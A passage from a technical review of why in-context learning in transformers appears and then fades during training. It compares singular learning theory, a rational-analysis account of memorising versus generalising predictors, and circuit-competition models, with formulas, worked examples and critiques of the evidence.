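Carroll and colleagues estimated each network's LLC after training. They used networks with a low M as proxies for dMMSE and those with a high M as proxies for ridge. For each estimate, they ran 8 independent chains of 4,000 SGLD steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. They set nβ to 30, γ to 0.01, the step size to 0.00005 and the batch size to 1,024.

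The theoretically recommended value of nβ is n / log n, or about 1,090 for n = 10,000. Carroll and colleagues first looked for settings at which the estimate hardly changed with the step size, then chose the largest nβ that met this condition, which was 30. At this lower value, the weights can move into regions of higher loss than they would at the recommended value, so the estimates may reflect the shape of the loss at some distance from the minimum.

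The results largely agreed with the predictions. The loss gap between ridge and dMMSE shrank as M grew. At high M, the estimated LLCs converged to the estimate for the network trained with unlimited tasks. The LLC was below this value at low M, rose with M, and crossed it at about the number of tasks where transience begins. The crossing is the strongest evidence for the view, because the estimates don't use the order in which the solutions appeared and so could have contradicted it.

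Above M = 32, though, the LLC of the networks used to represent dMMSE unexpectedly levelled off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly approximate dMMSE. Whatever the cause, this weakens one part of the explanation, because the turning point came more than four times as late at M = 128 as at M = 32, but the measured LLC gap did not keep growing over that range. On this account, the delay would have to come mainly from the shrinking loss gap. The earlier calculation shows that a smaller loss gap can greatly delay a crossover, but Carroll and colleagues did not test whether it produces these delays.

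The claim that dMMSE has a much higher LLC than ridge has not been tested directly at high M, because networks trained at high M never reach dMMSE and so provide no solution in which to measure its LLC. The comparison at low M uses a single LLC for ridge, taken from the network trained on unlimited tasks. Since the LLC depends on the data, a network that carried out ridge on data from 16 tasks might have a different LLC.

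The checks on the sampling gave mixed results. At 25 checkpoints from runs with different M, Carroll and colleagues compared the average loss in the first 10% of the retained steps with that in the last 50%. The difference was below 1% of the overall average at 16 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the difference between the same two averages with the random variation in the chain, gave values far outside the acceptable range for most chains. They disregarded these values because the test is sensitive to tiny trends when the samples lie close together.

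More troublingly, the chains that looked least settled included those at the final checkpoints of runs with low M, the networks used to represent dMMSE. Each chain starts at the trained weights, where the loss is low, and the loss then rises until it levels out. If it was still rising in these chains, the estimates of the local learning coefficient are too low, and the true crossing would lie at a smaller M. That would move the boundary between the ranges but might not change the pattern.

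### Bayesian posteriors and gradient training

The main gap in the argument is that the formula describes how a posterior changes as n grows, while the networks are trained by gradient descent. A posterior assigns a probability to every region of the weights at once, so it can move from one region to another however far apart they are. Gradient descent has only one setting of the weights at a time, and it can reach a better solution only if there is a path that its steps can follow. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cautions more generally that training need not find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

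To apply the formula, Carroll and colleagues treat further training steps as if they were further samples. The analogy is natural in their set-up, because every step uses newly drawn sequences. But the posterior multiplies the loss by n, so the loss gains weight relative to complexity as n grows. An ordinary gradient step uses the average loss of a batch throughout training, so something else would have to increase the loss's relative weight.

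*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two processes in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network has to reproduce six inputs after compressing them into two dimensions. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the most important solutions these arrows form regular polygons. The network represents only five of the inputs in the 5-gon and all six in the 6-gon.

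The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The difference of 1.5 has a simple origin. The 6-gon fixes three weights that the 5-gon leaves free, and each adds 1/2. Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect of the prior, which adds 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon relative to the 5-gon. The free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

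which gives n = 601. They then sampled the posterior for a range of n, with ten datasets for each, and saw it move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 samples. For the Bayesian learner, then, the formula predicted the switch well.

The match was looser when the same network was trained by gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus near the kinds of solutions that also matter for the posterior, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, a switch that the formula had predicted well for the posterior. They note that this switch may happen with a low probability per step, and that a Bayesian switch may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high-loss barrier.

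They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of samples. The converse need not hold. Of the eight kinds of transition they observed in training, the evidence was inconclusive for two, both at small n. If the hypothesis is right and a network moves from ridge to dMMSE, the posterior also makes that move at some number of samples. But the hypothesis does not predict whether or when the network will move, and Carroll and colleagues need at least the timing to explain how the turning point depends on M.

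Some evidence suggests that gradient descent responds to the LLC or something closely related. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous ones). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. This suggests that training favours simpler solutions among those that fit the data equally well. The results don't show how training trades simplicity against accuracy when the two conflict.

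### Attempts to close the gap

Theorists have tried to derive the connection, usually by treating the randomness of the batches as noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a standard version of the derivation. If the learning rate is small, the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise varies slowly with the weights, then gradient descent approximately samples from a tempered posterior, in which a temperature scales the influence of the loss. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the size of the batch and the dataset.

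This equivalence holds at equilibrium, so it does not by itself explain why structures form and then dissolve during training. If the learning rate is constant, so are the temperature and the balance between loss and complexity. In the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the learning rate was rising when the networks with intermediate M turned from ridge to dMMSE. A rising temperature reduces the influence of the loss, so by this formula it should have favoured the simpler solution. However, the formula may not apply directly to these experiments, because they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient.

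In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) give more attention to what gradient descent can reach. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where narrow passages slow the movement. Their experiments support this model, since the weights spread more slowly late in training than they would in ordinary random motion. In the model, the LLC helps determine how fast the weights spread, and their distribution settles to a tempered posterior adjusted for accessibility. However, the result describes a region where the LLC is roughly constant, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker say tends to hold away from transitions. It therefore leaves out the transitions, the part of training that an explanation of transience most needs to cover.

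The most general result so far concerns movement between solutions with equal loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies continuous-time gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. As the learning rate goes to zero, the process stays on the set of weights with zero loss. Larsson's analysis indicates that it then moves from parts of this set with a high LLC to parts with a lower LLC, and that the pull toward the lower-LLC parts grows without limit near them.

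The loss θ₁²θ₂⁴ illustrates this. Away from the origin, points on the line θ₁ = 0 have an LLC of 1/2, because the loss rises quadratically in θ₁, and points on the line θ₂ = 0 have an LLC of 1/4. A process that starts on the line θ₁ = 0 wanders along it until it reaches the origin, where the lines meet, and then stays on the line θ₂ = 0 permanently.

Larsson's analysis gives a mechanism for the bias towards simple solutions, but the switch from ridge to dMMSE is towards a more complex solution, with a higher LLC and a lower loss. Larsson leaves open whether a similar theory could describe movement among solutions that are only close to the minimum. The analysis requires a smooth (real-analytic) loss, which excludes networks with some common activation functions, and it does not prove that the process converges to the proposed limit. It also concerns the loss on a fixed set of samples, whereas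 Watanabe's theory describes how the posterior behaves as the number of samples grows.

The connection between the Bayesian theory and gradient training thus remains a conjecture. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to stages in gradient training. Carroll and colleagues likewise refer to a principle, not yet known, that would resemble the Bayesian one.

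### Smaller terms and predictions after the fact

Even for a Bayesian learner, the crossover calculation assumes that the smaller terms of the free energy formula cancel between the two solutions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, especially when n is small. In the toy network, without the 2.75 from the prior, the predicted switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon would come at about 445 samples instead of 601. Nobody knows how large these terms are for transformers.

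Grokking ends in a simpler solution with about the same loss as the memorising one before it. The two main terms of the log-odds would favour the simpler solution from the start, so they can't explain why the network memorises first. Carroll and colleagues point out that the smaller terms could allow the network to move from the memorising solution to the simpler one. That would keep grokking within the theory, but it would also make the theory harder to refute unless researchers can measure those terms independently.

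It is also uncertain which solutions the formula should compare. The LLC for ridge comes from a fully trained network with unlimited tasks, while a network with 16 tasks comes closest to ridge very early in training. These two states produce similar predictions but may differ internally and in complexity. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that an intermediate solution, rather than the final one, shapes the earlier part of training. Their estimates of the LLC during training are harder to interpret than those at the end.

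Finally, most of the evidence for the LLC comes from looking back over finished runs. For example, Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the estimated LLC of a small language model coincided with events such as the formation of induction heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers detect such transitions and match them to known events only after training. They write that no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

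The regression study is open to the same objection. Carroll and colleagues measured the LLC of solutions their networks had already reached, and explained a pattern that earlier experiments had found. A stronger test would be to predict the turning point for a new value of M before training the network. This would require a rule for converting training steps into an effective number of samples, which the theory does not yet include.

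## The view that the network weighs strategies rationally

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, proposes a rule for converting training steps into an effective number of samples. Like Carroll and colleagues, they explain transience by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they compare two ideal predictors, one that memorises and one that generalises, instead of the regions of weights that Carroll and colleagues compare. They can therefore calculate the loss and complexity of both predictors without examining a trained network.

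Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis, a method that John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. A rational analysis explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its environment, given its goal and computational limits, without specifying the mechanism behind it. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low training loss, and the limits come from the architecture and the optimiser. The researchers work out what an ideal learner with these limits would predict, then check whether transformers make the same predictions.

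### The odds between two predictors

The ideal learner has two hypotheses about where sequences come from. The memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the M training tasks, and the generalising predictor assumes that it comes from the whole distribution of possible tasks. In linear regression these are dMMSE and ridge. The learner starts with prior odds between them, updates the odds as it sees training sequences, and predicts with the weighted average

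p_mem × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p_mem) × (generalising prediction),

where p_mem is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor. After N training steps, the log-odds in its favour are

log (p_mem / p_gen) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (log 2)(K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Here ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's, and K is a predictor's complexity in bits.

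The loss term rests on an assumption about how efficiently networks learn. For an ideal Bayesian learner, every new sequence adds the same evidence on average, so N sequences would contribute NΔL. But a network's loss typically falls as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α, so later steps reduce the loss less than earlier ones. Wurgaft and colleagues sum A/n^α over the first N steps, which gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and divide by the predictor's loss. They treat the result, γN^(1−α), as the effective number of samples. This step is loose because they treat γ as a constant, even though the loss they divide by differs between the two predictors and changes with M.

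The complexity term is the simplicity prior. Algorithmic information theory gives a predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements it. Wurgaft and colleagues replace K with K^β to allow for how hard it is for a transformer to implement the predictor. This penalty stays fixed throughout training, whereas the one in the free energy formula grows with log n.

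That leaves three free parameters:

- α sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps give only twice as much evidence.
- γ scales the evidence and absorbs details such as the batch size.
- β sets how heavily complexity counts. Suppose the memorising program takes 12,000 bits and the generalising one 4,000. With β = 1, the prior odds against memorising are 2^8000 to 1. With β = 0.2, they are about 2.4 to 1.

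Removing any of the three worsened the fit to real networks. Without α, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much too soon, and without β it penalised complexity far too heavily.

To see how the terms combine, take α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.06 and a complexity term of 6:

| Steps (N) | Loss term | Log-odds for memorising | p_mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
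| 22,500 | 9 | 3 | 0.95 |

The network relies mainly on generalising at first because the prior favours the shorter program, then mainly on memorising once enough evidence has accumulated. Halving the loss gap would delay this switch from 10,000 steps to 40,000.

### Program length as a measure of complexity

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. For each predictor, they compress its Python code, without comments, together with any numbers it has to store. They do this with four standard programs and use the smallest result. The memorising predictor's size grows with M because it has to store all its training tasks, which are random draws and therefore hard to compress. The generalising predictor stores no tasks, so its size does not change with M.

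Researchers can estimate the LLC only for solutions that some trained network has reached, but they can estimate program length for any predictor, including dMMSE at high M. However, an operation that takes one line of Python may be hard for a transformer to learn, and one that takes many lines may be easy. Wurgaft and colleagues call their assumption of a simple relation between program length and how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement a crucial limitation.

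*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that in Pythia, a family of language models, estimates of the LLC closely tracked how far the models could be compressed. This result does not fill the gap, because it concerns compressing the trained network itself, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues compress a program that no network runs.

The measure failed in three of the classification experiments. When M was low, the two programs were about the same size and the two predictors had about the same loss, so the formula clearly favoured neither, but the transformers were very close to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues concluded that storing a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than copying from the context. When they multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in these experiments, the formula fitted well, though it still underestimated memorising at some low values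 of M. The LLC estimates for regression had the right order at low M without such a correction.

### Three settings and a relative distance

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task:

| Setting | One task | Generalising predictor | Memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn: a list of probabilities for 8 to 16 types of ball | Counts the balls drawn so far, adding 1 for each type | Infers which stored urn the balls came from |
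| Linear regression | A vector of 8 to 16 numbers | Ridge | dMMSE |
| Binary classification | An item with a label, 0 or 1 | Finds similar items in the sequence and uses their labels | Finds similar stored items and uses their labels |

Each classification sequence contains noisy versions of many labelled items, then another noisy version of one of them, and the network must give the label of that last item. The memorising predictor ignores the earlier items, so this setting resembles the character task, where the network can use either in-context or in-weights learning.

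The number of tasks, M, took 11 values from 4 to 4,096, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues also varied sequence length, task dimension and MLP width, which gave 72 maps of behaviour over training and across M. Transience appeared at intermediate M in all three settings, although in classification often at only one or two values. It appeared even in the balls-and-urns network, which has a single layer and never forms induction heads.

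To place a network between the two predictors, they compute its relative distance,

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, with r = (d(network, gen) − d(network, mem)) / d(gen, mem),

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The value is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. If the predictors are 10 units apart, and the network is 2 units from generalising and 8 from memorising, then r = −0.6 and d_rel = 0.2.

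This measure assumes that the network lies on a line between the predictors. A network 50 units from both would score 0.5, the same as one halfway between them, so the absolute distances matter too, especially for the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the task diversity threshold keep approaching ridge. At M = 256 and M = 512, the networks were approaching both predictors, but dMMSE faster, so they had not begun to lose the generalising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues present the rising relative distance in these networks as a refutation of the claim, and think that the networks would probably begin to lose the generalising solution after very long training.

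### How well the formula predicts behaviour

For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues chose the three parameters that brought the weighted average closest to the network's predictions. They fitted 80% of the combinations of N and M and held out the rest. Averaged over the maps, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions in regression, had an agreement of 0.92 with the network in classification, and reached a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. The calculated p_mem also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured relative distance in every setting, although they had not fitted it to that measure.

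These averages cover whole maps, and the held-out fifth is not scored separately. The held-out points are also a mild test, because other checkpoints from the same run may be among the fitted points. In two of the settings, the colour scale for errors ends at the error of a baseline that always outputs the average of the task distribution. Almost any trained network would beat that baseline, so comparing against it does little to show whether this formula is better than a rival one. The method of Park and colleagues is a more demanding comparison. It fits a separate mixing weight for every combination of N and M, which takes more than 900 parameters for many of the maps, and it can't predict a combination it has not fitted.

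The formula applies only after an initial stretch of training. At N = 0 it favours the generalising predictor, although an untrained network can't generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore start using it once the best mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well, with a cut-off they chose by hand. The theory gives a reason to prefer the generalising solution early on, but it doesn't explain how a network builds that solution or how long this takes.

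### How the time to memorise grows with the number of tasks

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the step N* at which memorising overtakes generalising:

N* = [(log 2)(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

As the number of tasks M increases, the memorising program gets longer and the loss gap shrinks. Both changes delay the crossover, and the exponent, which is above 1, magnifies the delay. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the crossover point N* would grow superlinearly, so that doubling M would more than double N*.

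They tested this with balls and urns, training for 2 million steps at M = 256 and 10 million at M = 512, with a decaying learning rate. The growth was superlinear and the predictions mostly held, but at the last two observed points the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. Those points are the most informative because they lie furthest beyond the ordinary runs.

In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, the step of closest approach to ridge grew only as about M^0.47. The two results don't conflict, because closest approach marks the start of the retreat from the generalising solution and N* marks the halfway point of that retreat. The formula can't be used to predict when the retreat starts, because p_mem only rises with N, which implies that error on new tasks is lowest at the start of training.

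Gibson and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the rational account, found a different form of growth in their Markov-chain networks. They measured the time from when counting began until the training loss fell below that of the counting rule. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − M)², where M is the number of chains, so halving the distance between M and 7,000 quadrupled the time. They infer that a network trained on more than 7,000 chains never memorises them, and suggest that its second MLP can't decode so many stored chains. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from that MLP cut the limit about tenfold.

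In the rational account, N* becomes infinite only if the loss gap vanishes, so a network with 8,000 chains should still memorise eventually. No training run can prove that a network would never memorise, but the two formulas also predict differently shaped curves below the limit, which experiments could compare. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLPs memorise more, which they describe as a smaller β. This result doesn't distinguish between the two formulas, because a larger capacity would have the same effect.

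### Objections and replies

A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that the weights contain two strategies. In regression, a network that outputs 0.85 where ridge gives 0.71 and dMMSE gives 1.0 might be averaging two internal answers, or it might have a single mechanism that produces an intermediate value. The fit is still informative, because one value of p_mem has to work for all sequences at a given checkpoint. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that their model's predictive power supports it as an abstraction, and that they deliberately leave the mechanism to other work. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that Bayesian-looking predictions don't show that the training was Bayesian.

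The model also departs from full Bayesian reasoning. An ideal learner would revise the odds between the two predictors within each sequence as well as during training. Suppose training has left odds of 20 to 1 for memorising, and a sequence from a new task is 1,000 times more probable under the generalising predictor. The revised odds would be 50 to 1 for generalising, so the learner would still handle the new task well. The formula instead keeps p_mem at 0.95 whatever the sequence contains. This matters for transience because the ability that the network loses is handling new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and they name new tasks as an important next step.

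Another weak point is that Wurgaft and colleagues selected the two candidate predictors in advance. They reply that alternatives, such as always predicting the average, describe the networks poorly after a very short period of training. They also expect the model could be extended to Markov chains, where networks pass through four strategies, but they have not done so.

Three parameters are few for 11 training runs, but Wurgaft and colleagues refit them for each map, so the formula can't predict how a new architecture will behave before it is trained. They also infer α from the network's predictions, although it is supposed to describe the fall in the loss. Measuring α from the loss curve would have provided an independent check.

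Some networks also stop short of the end point the formula predicts. With a constant learning rate, the relative distance often levelled off below 1, whereas a rational learner would go on to memorise completely. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted path, as one would expect if a lower rate gives the loss more influence. In regression, however, this worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises from zero, but failed with 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their assumptions don't account for this.

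The most direct challenge from 2026 comes from Turnbull and Simon, who contrast accounts based on mixing two solutions with their theory, which fits no curves to training runs. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 regression tasks and varied only the distribution of the tasks, mainly its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then memorised. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the excess kurtosis to 0.3 times its usual value, memorising began later, and when they removed it, the network kept generalising to the end of training.

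The memorising program has to store 256 vectors in every case, so its length should hardly change. Under the formula, the delay would then have to come from a smaller loss gap on the training tasks or from different values of the fitted parameters. Turnbull and Simon did not calculate the odds for their sets of tasks. Calculating them would test the rational account on data where the number of tasks can't explain the result.

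## The view that circuits race at different speeds and share parts

The free energy formula and the rational account both rank finished solutions by loss and complexity. Neither accounts for how long a network takes to learn a solution, which is the starting point for a third group of researchers. In their view, a network develops several circuits at once. The circuit it learns fastest appears first, and the one that fits the data best lasts. Because all the circuits are trained on the same loss, progress in one leaves less error for the others to remove. Circuits may also compete for the same parts of the network, or share them.

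### Early evidence of competition

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested their idea that in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for room in the residual stream. If they do, a wider stream should reduce the competition. ICL accuracy did peak higher in wider networks, and it then declined more gradually.

To check whether wider networks are simply better at ICL, the researchers trained some networks on sequences that only ICL could solve and others on sequences that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. Widening the network therefore prolonged ICL even though it mainly helped IWL, which is hard to explain unless the two strategies interfere with each other. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not measure how much of the stream either strategy used.

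They also applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it faded much less when they penalised only the MLP layers or only the network that encodes the drawings. Earlier studies had located stored associations in MLP layers, so a penalty there should hinder IWL in particular.

These experiments suggest why ICL fades once IWL is available, but not why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues left that question open in 2023. Their guesses included quirks of the optimiser and lucky starting weights.

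### A race between matching and memorising

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked out the race mathematically for a simpler task. Each of M items is a random vector with a fixed label, +1 or −1. A sequence contains 100 labelled items followed by an exact copy of one of them without its label, which the network must give. The network has one attention layer and a three-layer MLP.

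The network memorised the labels and never acquired ICL when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, and always acquired ICL when there were far more. Near 10,000, some runs acquired ICL and others only memorised the labels, depending on the random starting weights, with few results in between.

A natural explanation is that the MLP runs out of capacity and the network has to use the context instead. Nguyen and Reddy argue that timing sets the threshold here. In their simplified model, the MLP sees only the query and the attention head only compares the query with the context. The network adds their two outputs to get the log-odds of the label +1. Two numbers describe the head: s, which sets how sharply it attends to a match, and w, which sets how strongly the copied label counts. With C examples in the context, the matching one receives a share

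e^s / (e^s + C − 1)

of the attention. For C = 100, this share is 0.01 at s = 0, 0.60 at s = 5 and 0.996 at s = 10.

Both numbers start near zero. Early in training, they change at the rates

dw/dt = (r/C)(e^s − kw) and ds/dt = (r/C) w e^s,

where k lies between 0 and 1, and r is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. The sharpness s can hardly grow until w has grown, and then each speeds up the other. This is why ICL appears abruptly after a long flat stretch.

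The factor r links the two circuits. It starts at 0.5, when the MLP is guessing. By the time the MLP has reduced r to 0.05, the head learns ten times more slowly than at the start, and if r reaches zero first, ICL never forms. The head hardly slows the MLP at this stage because it contributes almost nothing to the output.

If the MLP never memorised anything, the head would need a time of about

t_ICL ≈ √(2π) C e^(−s₀),

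where s₀ is the starting value of s. Small differences in s₀ change this time exponentially, which accounts for the mixed results near the threshold. If the MLP does memorise, ICL forms only if 2∫r dt, taken over the whole of training, exceeds t_ICL.

Nguyen and Reddy measured this integral in MLPs trained separately. It was finite for every M they tried from 500 to 50,000, so these MLPs had the capacity to memorise well beyond the threshold. It grew as about M^0.7. Setting it equal to t_ICL gives a threshold proportional to C^(1/0.7), or C^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The measured exponent in the transformer was 1.41. This is strong support, because the 0.7 came from networks with no attention. Capacity may still set the limit elsewhere, as Gibson and colleagues infer for one boundary in their Markov-chain networks.

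The model also predicts that balancing the labels in each context can hinder ICL. When labels are random, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the majority label in the context, because its copy is one of the 100 examples. This weak correlation pushes w in the right direction. If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the correlation disappears and the head can drift the wrong way. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks on such data for each M, many more of them failed to acquire ICL, and the threshold rose greatly.

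### Why the early winner fades in this model

Once the head has learned to copy, the MLP has little error left to remove, and memorising slows by a factor of about e^(−w). At w = 5 it is about 150 times slower, but it does not stop. If there is a penalty of strength λ on w, the loss is approximately

q e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where q falls from 1 towards 0 as the MLP memorises. The best value of w satisfies w e^w = q/λ. With λ = 0.001, it falls as follows.

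| Probability of the right label from the MLP alone | q | Best copying strength (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The formula is only approximate when w is small, but it clearly implies that copying fades when it no longer reduces the loss enough to justify the weights it needs.

Without the penalty, w keeps growing and ICL never fades. Nguyen and Reddy saw transience in their transformer only when they penalised the attention head more heavily than the MLP. This fits poorly with the 2023 experiments, where ICL faded without any penalty and a uniform penalty preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy note that a uniform penalty may affect the circuits of a larger network in ways that are hard to separate. That might explain why the uniform penalty preserved ICL, but it can't explain why ICL faded without a penalty. Their explanation for why ICL comes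 first is well tested, but their explanation for why it disappears is much weaker.

### Rare classes favour the context

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, look for the reason in the accuracy each strategy can reach. Their model is a mixture,

f(x) = ϑ(x) g(x) + (1 − ϑ(x)) h(x),

where g uses only the query and h only the context. The share ϑ can differ from one input to another, so the model can use IWL for some classes and ICL for others.

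The in-weights predictor g improves each time a class appears. For ten classes with noiseless labels, one standard estimator gives the right label a probability of (n + 1/2)/(n + 5) after n appearances. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, weighted by their examples' similarity to the query. It can use a class it has never seen, but its attention has limited sharpness, so irrelevant labels always get some weight. With four irrelevant examples out of eight in the context, and the settings that Chan and colleagues use for illustration, the loss of h can't fall below about 0.127.

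| Appearances of the class (n) | Probability of the right label from g | Loss of g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 33 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With these numbers, g overtakes the best possible h after a class has appeared about 33 times. That takes 3,300 sequences for a class that makes up 1% of sequences, and 330,000 for one that makes up 0.01%. ICL therefore has the advantage while the network has seen few examples of a class, but with enough training it loses that advantage for every class.

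This comparison uses the error on new data, which a network doesn't observe directly. Chan and colleagues address this with regret, the total loss a learner has accumulated minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor chosen afterwards. The network predicts each new training example before updating on it, so its loss on that example measures its error on new data. Common gradient methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of examples, at least for simple problems such as learning ϑ and g in this model. The average loss per example then approaches that of the best predictor, and ϑ comes to favour whichever of g and h has done better on each input. Because ϑ depends on accumulated losses, the switch to g may come some time after g becomes more accurate than h.

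The argument assumes that the network can learn a good h, and Chan and colleagues leave out how long that takes. It therefore complements Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which the main quantity is the time it takes to build the matching circuit.

Chan and colleagues tested the idea on Omniglot with 20 common characters, which supplied 90% of the queries, and 1,603 rare ones. ICL appeared and later faded for the rare characters but never appeared for the common ones. A rare character came up about 200 times in 100,000 training steps, and a common one reached a similar count within about the first 200 steps.

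In these runs, however, a tenth of the sequences had no match in the context, so only IWL could solve every sequence. The 2023 case, where every query has a match, is harder, and Chan and colleagues got mixed results on it. ICL lasted through millions of steps with artificial inputs and one example in the context, but it weakened without disappearing with Omniglot and two examples. Their theory would predict both outcomes if they knew which strategy was better in the end, but they could not measure this because a network trained for ICL may end up using IWL.

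One of their results goes against the theory. When they added heavy noise to the Omniglot images, a network trained only for IWL never became more accurate than one trained only for ICL. The ordinary network still lost ICL as the amount of data grew.

### Two strategies that share a layer

In the 2024 models, matching and memorising are separate and only compete. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that the two strategies in their network also help each other. They call this coopetition, a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

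The network has two layers of eight attention heads, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and no MLPs. It trains on 12,800 Omniglot characters, and each sequence has two labelled drawings and a query. One of the two always shows the same character as the query, but is usually a different drawing of it.

The researchers tracked the balance between strategies with the flipped-label test, which they call the Flip test. They counted only the two labels in the context as possible answers. A score of 1 means pure ICL, and a score of 0 means the model answers from stored associations. The score first rose close to 1 and later fell to 0.

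The final strategy was context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the hybrid mentioned earlier, rather than pure IWL. When the context contained neither a matching drawing nor the right label, accuracy was only about 0.08% even after a run 16 times as long, compared with 0.008% for guessing. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the network picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

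In both strategies, a second-layer head attends from the query to one of the labels and copies it. The strategies differ in what the first layer has written at the label's position. The flipped sequence X 25, Y 24, X illustrates this difference.

- Under ICL, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, so the position of label 25 carries information about the drawing X. The second-layer head finds X there and copies 25.
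- Under CIWL, first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that they turn each label into a typical image of its character, so that the position of label 24 carries something like X. The same second-layer head then copies 24.

The researchers could not verify this translation directly, but the second layer does depend on the first under CIWL. When they removed the first layer's effect on the keys, which the second layer compares with the query, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to guessing. Removing the first layer's effect on the queries reduced accuracy only to 95.4%.

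Swapping weights between checkpoints supported this division of labour. Second-layer weights from the end of training reproduced the original behaviour in earlier checkpoints. When the researchers instead put the first layer and input embedding from one checkpoint into all later ones, the network's behaviour stayed much as it had been at the chosen checkpoint. The change from ICL to CIWL therefore happens mainly in the first layer. The two strategies compete little in the second layer, but they compete in the first because a head there can't fully attend to both the previous token and the current one.

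### How the late strategy helps the early one

Singh and colleagues tested whether a network learns ICL as quickly when nothing else works. They assigned new labels to the characters in every sequence, so that stored associations were useless. The loss stayed near 0.69, the value they identify with guessing between the two labels in the context, for much longer than ICL had needed to emerge on the ordinary data. This suggests that ICL's early emergence on that data was not simply due to its being quick to learn.

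They then repeated the run with the second layer and output weights frozen at their values from the end of an ordinary run, when the network was using CIWL. This time the network learned ICL quickly, because it only had to form the right first layer. That is much easier than forming both layers at once, since neither half of the circuit is much use without the other.

However, ICL had been present earlier in that ordinary run and might have shaped the borrowed weights. So the researchers trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve, and borrowed its second layer from different points in training. Weights saved between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences enabled ICL. Earlier weights did not, presumably because the useful structure had not yet formed. Neither did later weights, which Singh and colleagues think had become too specialised for CIWL.

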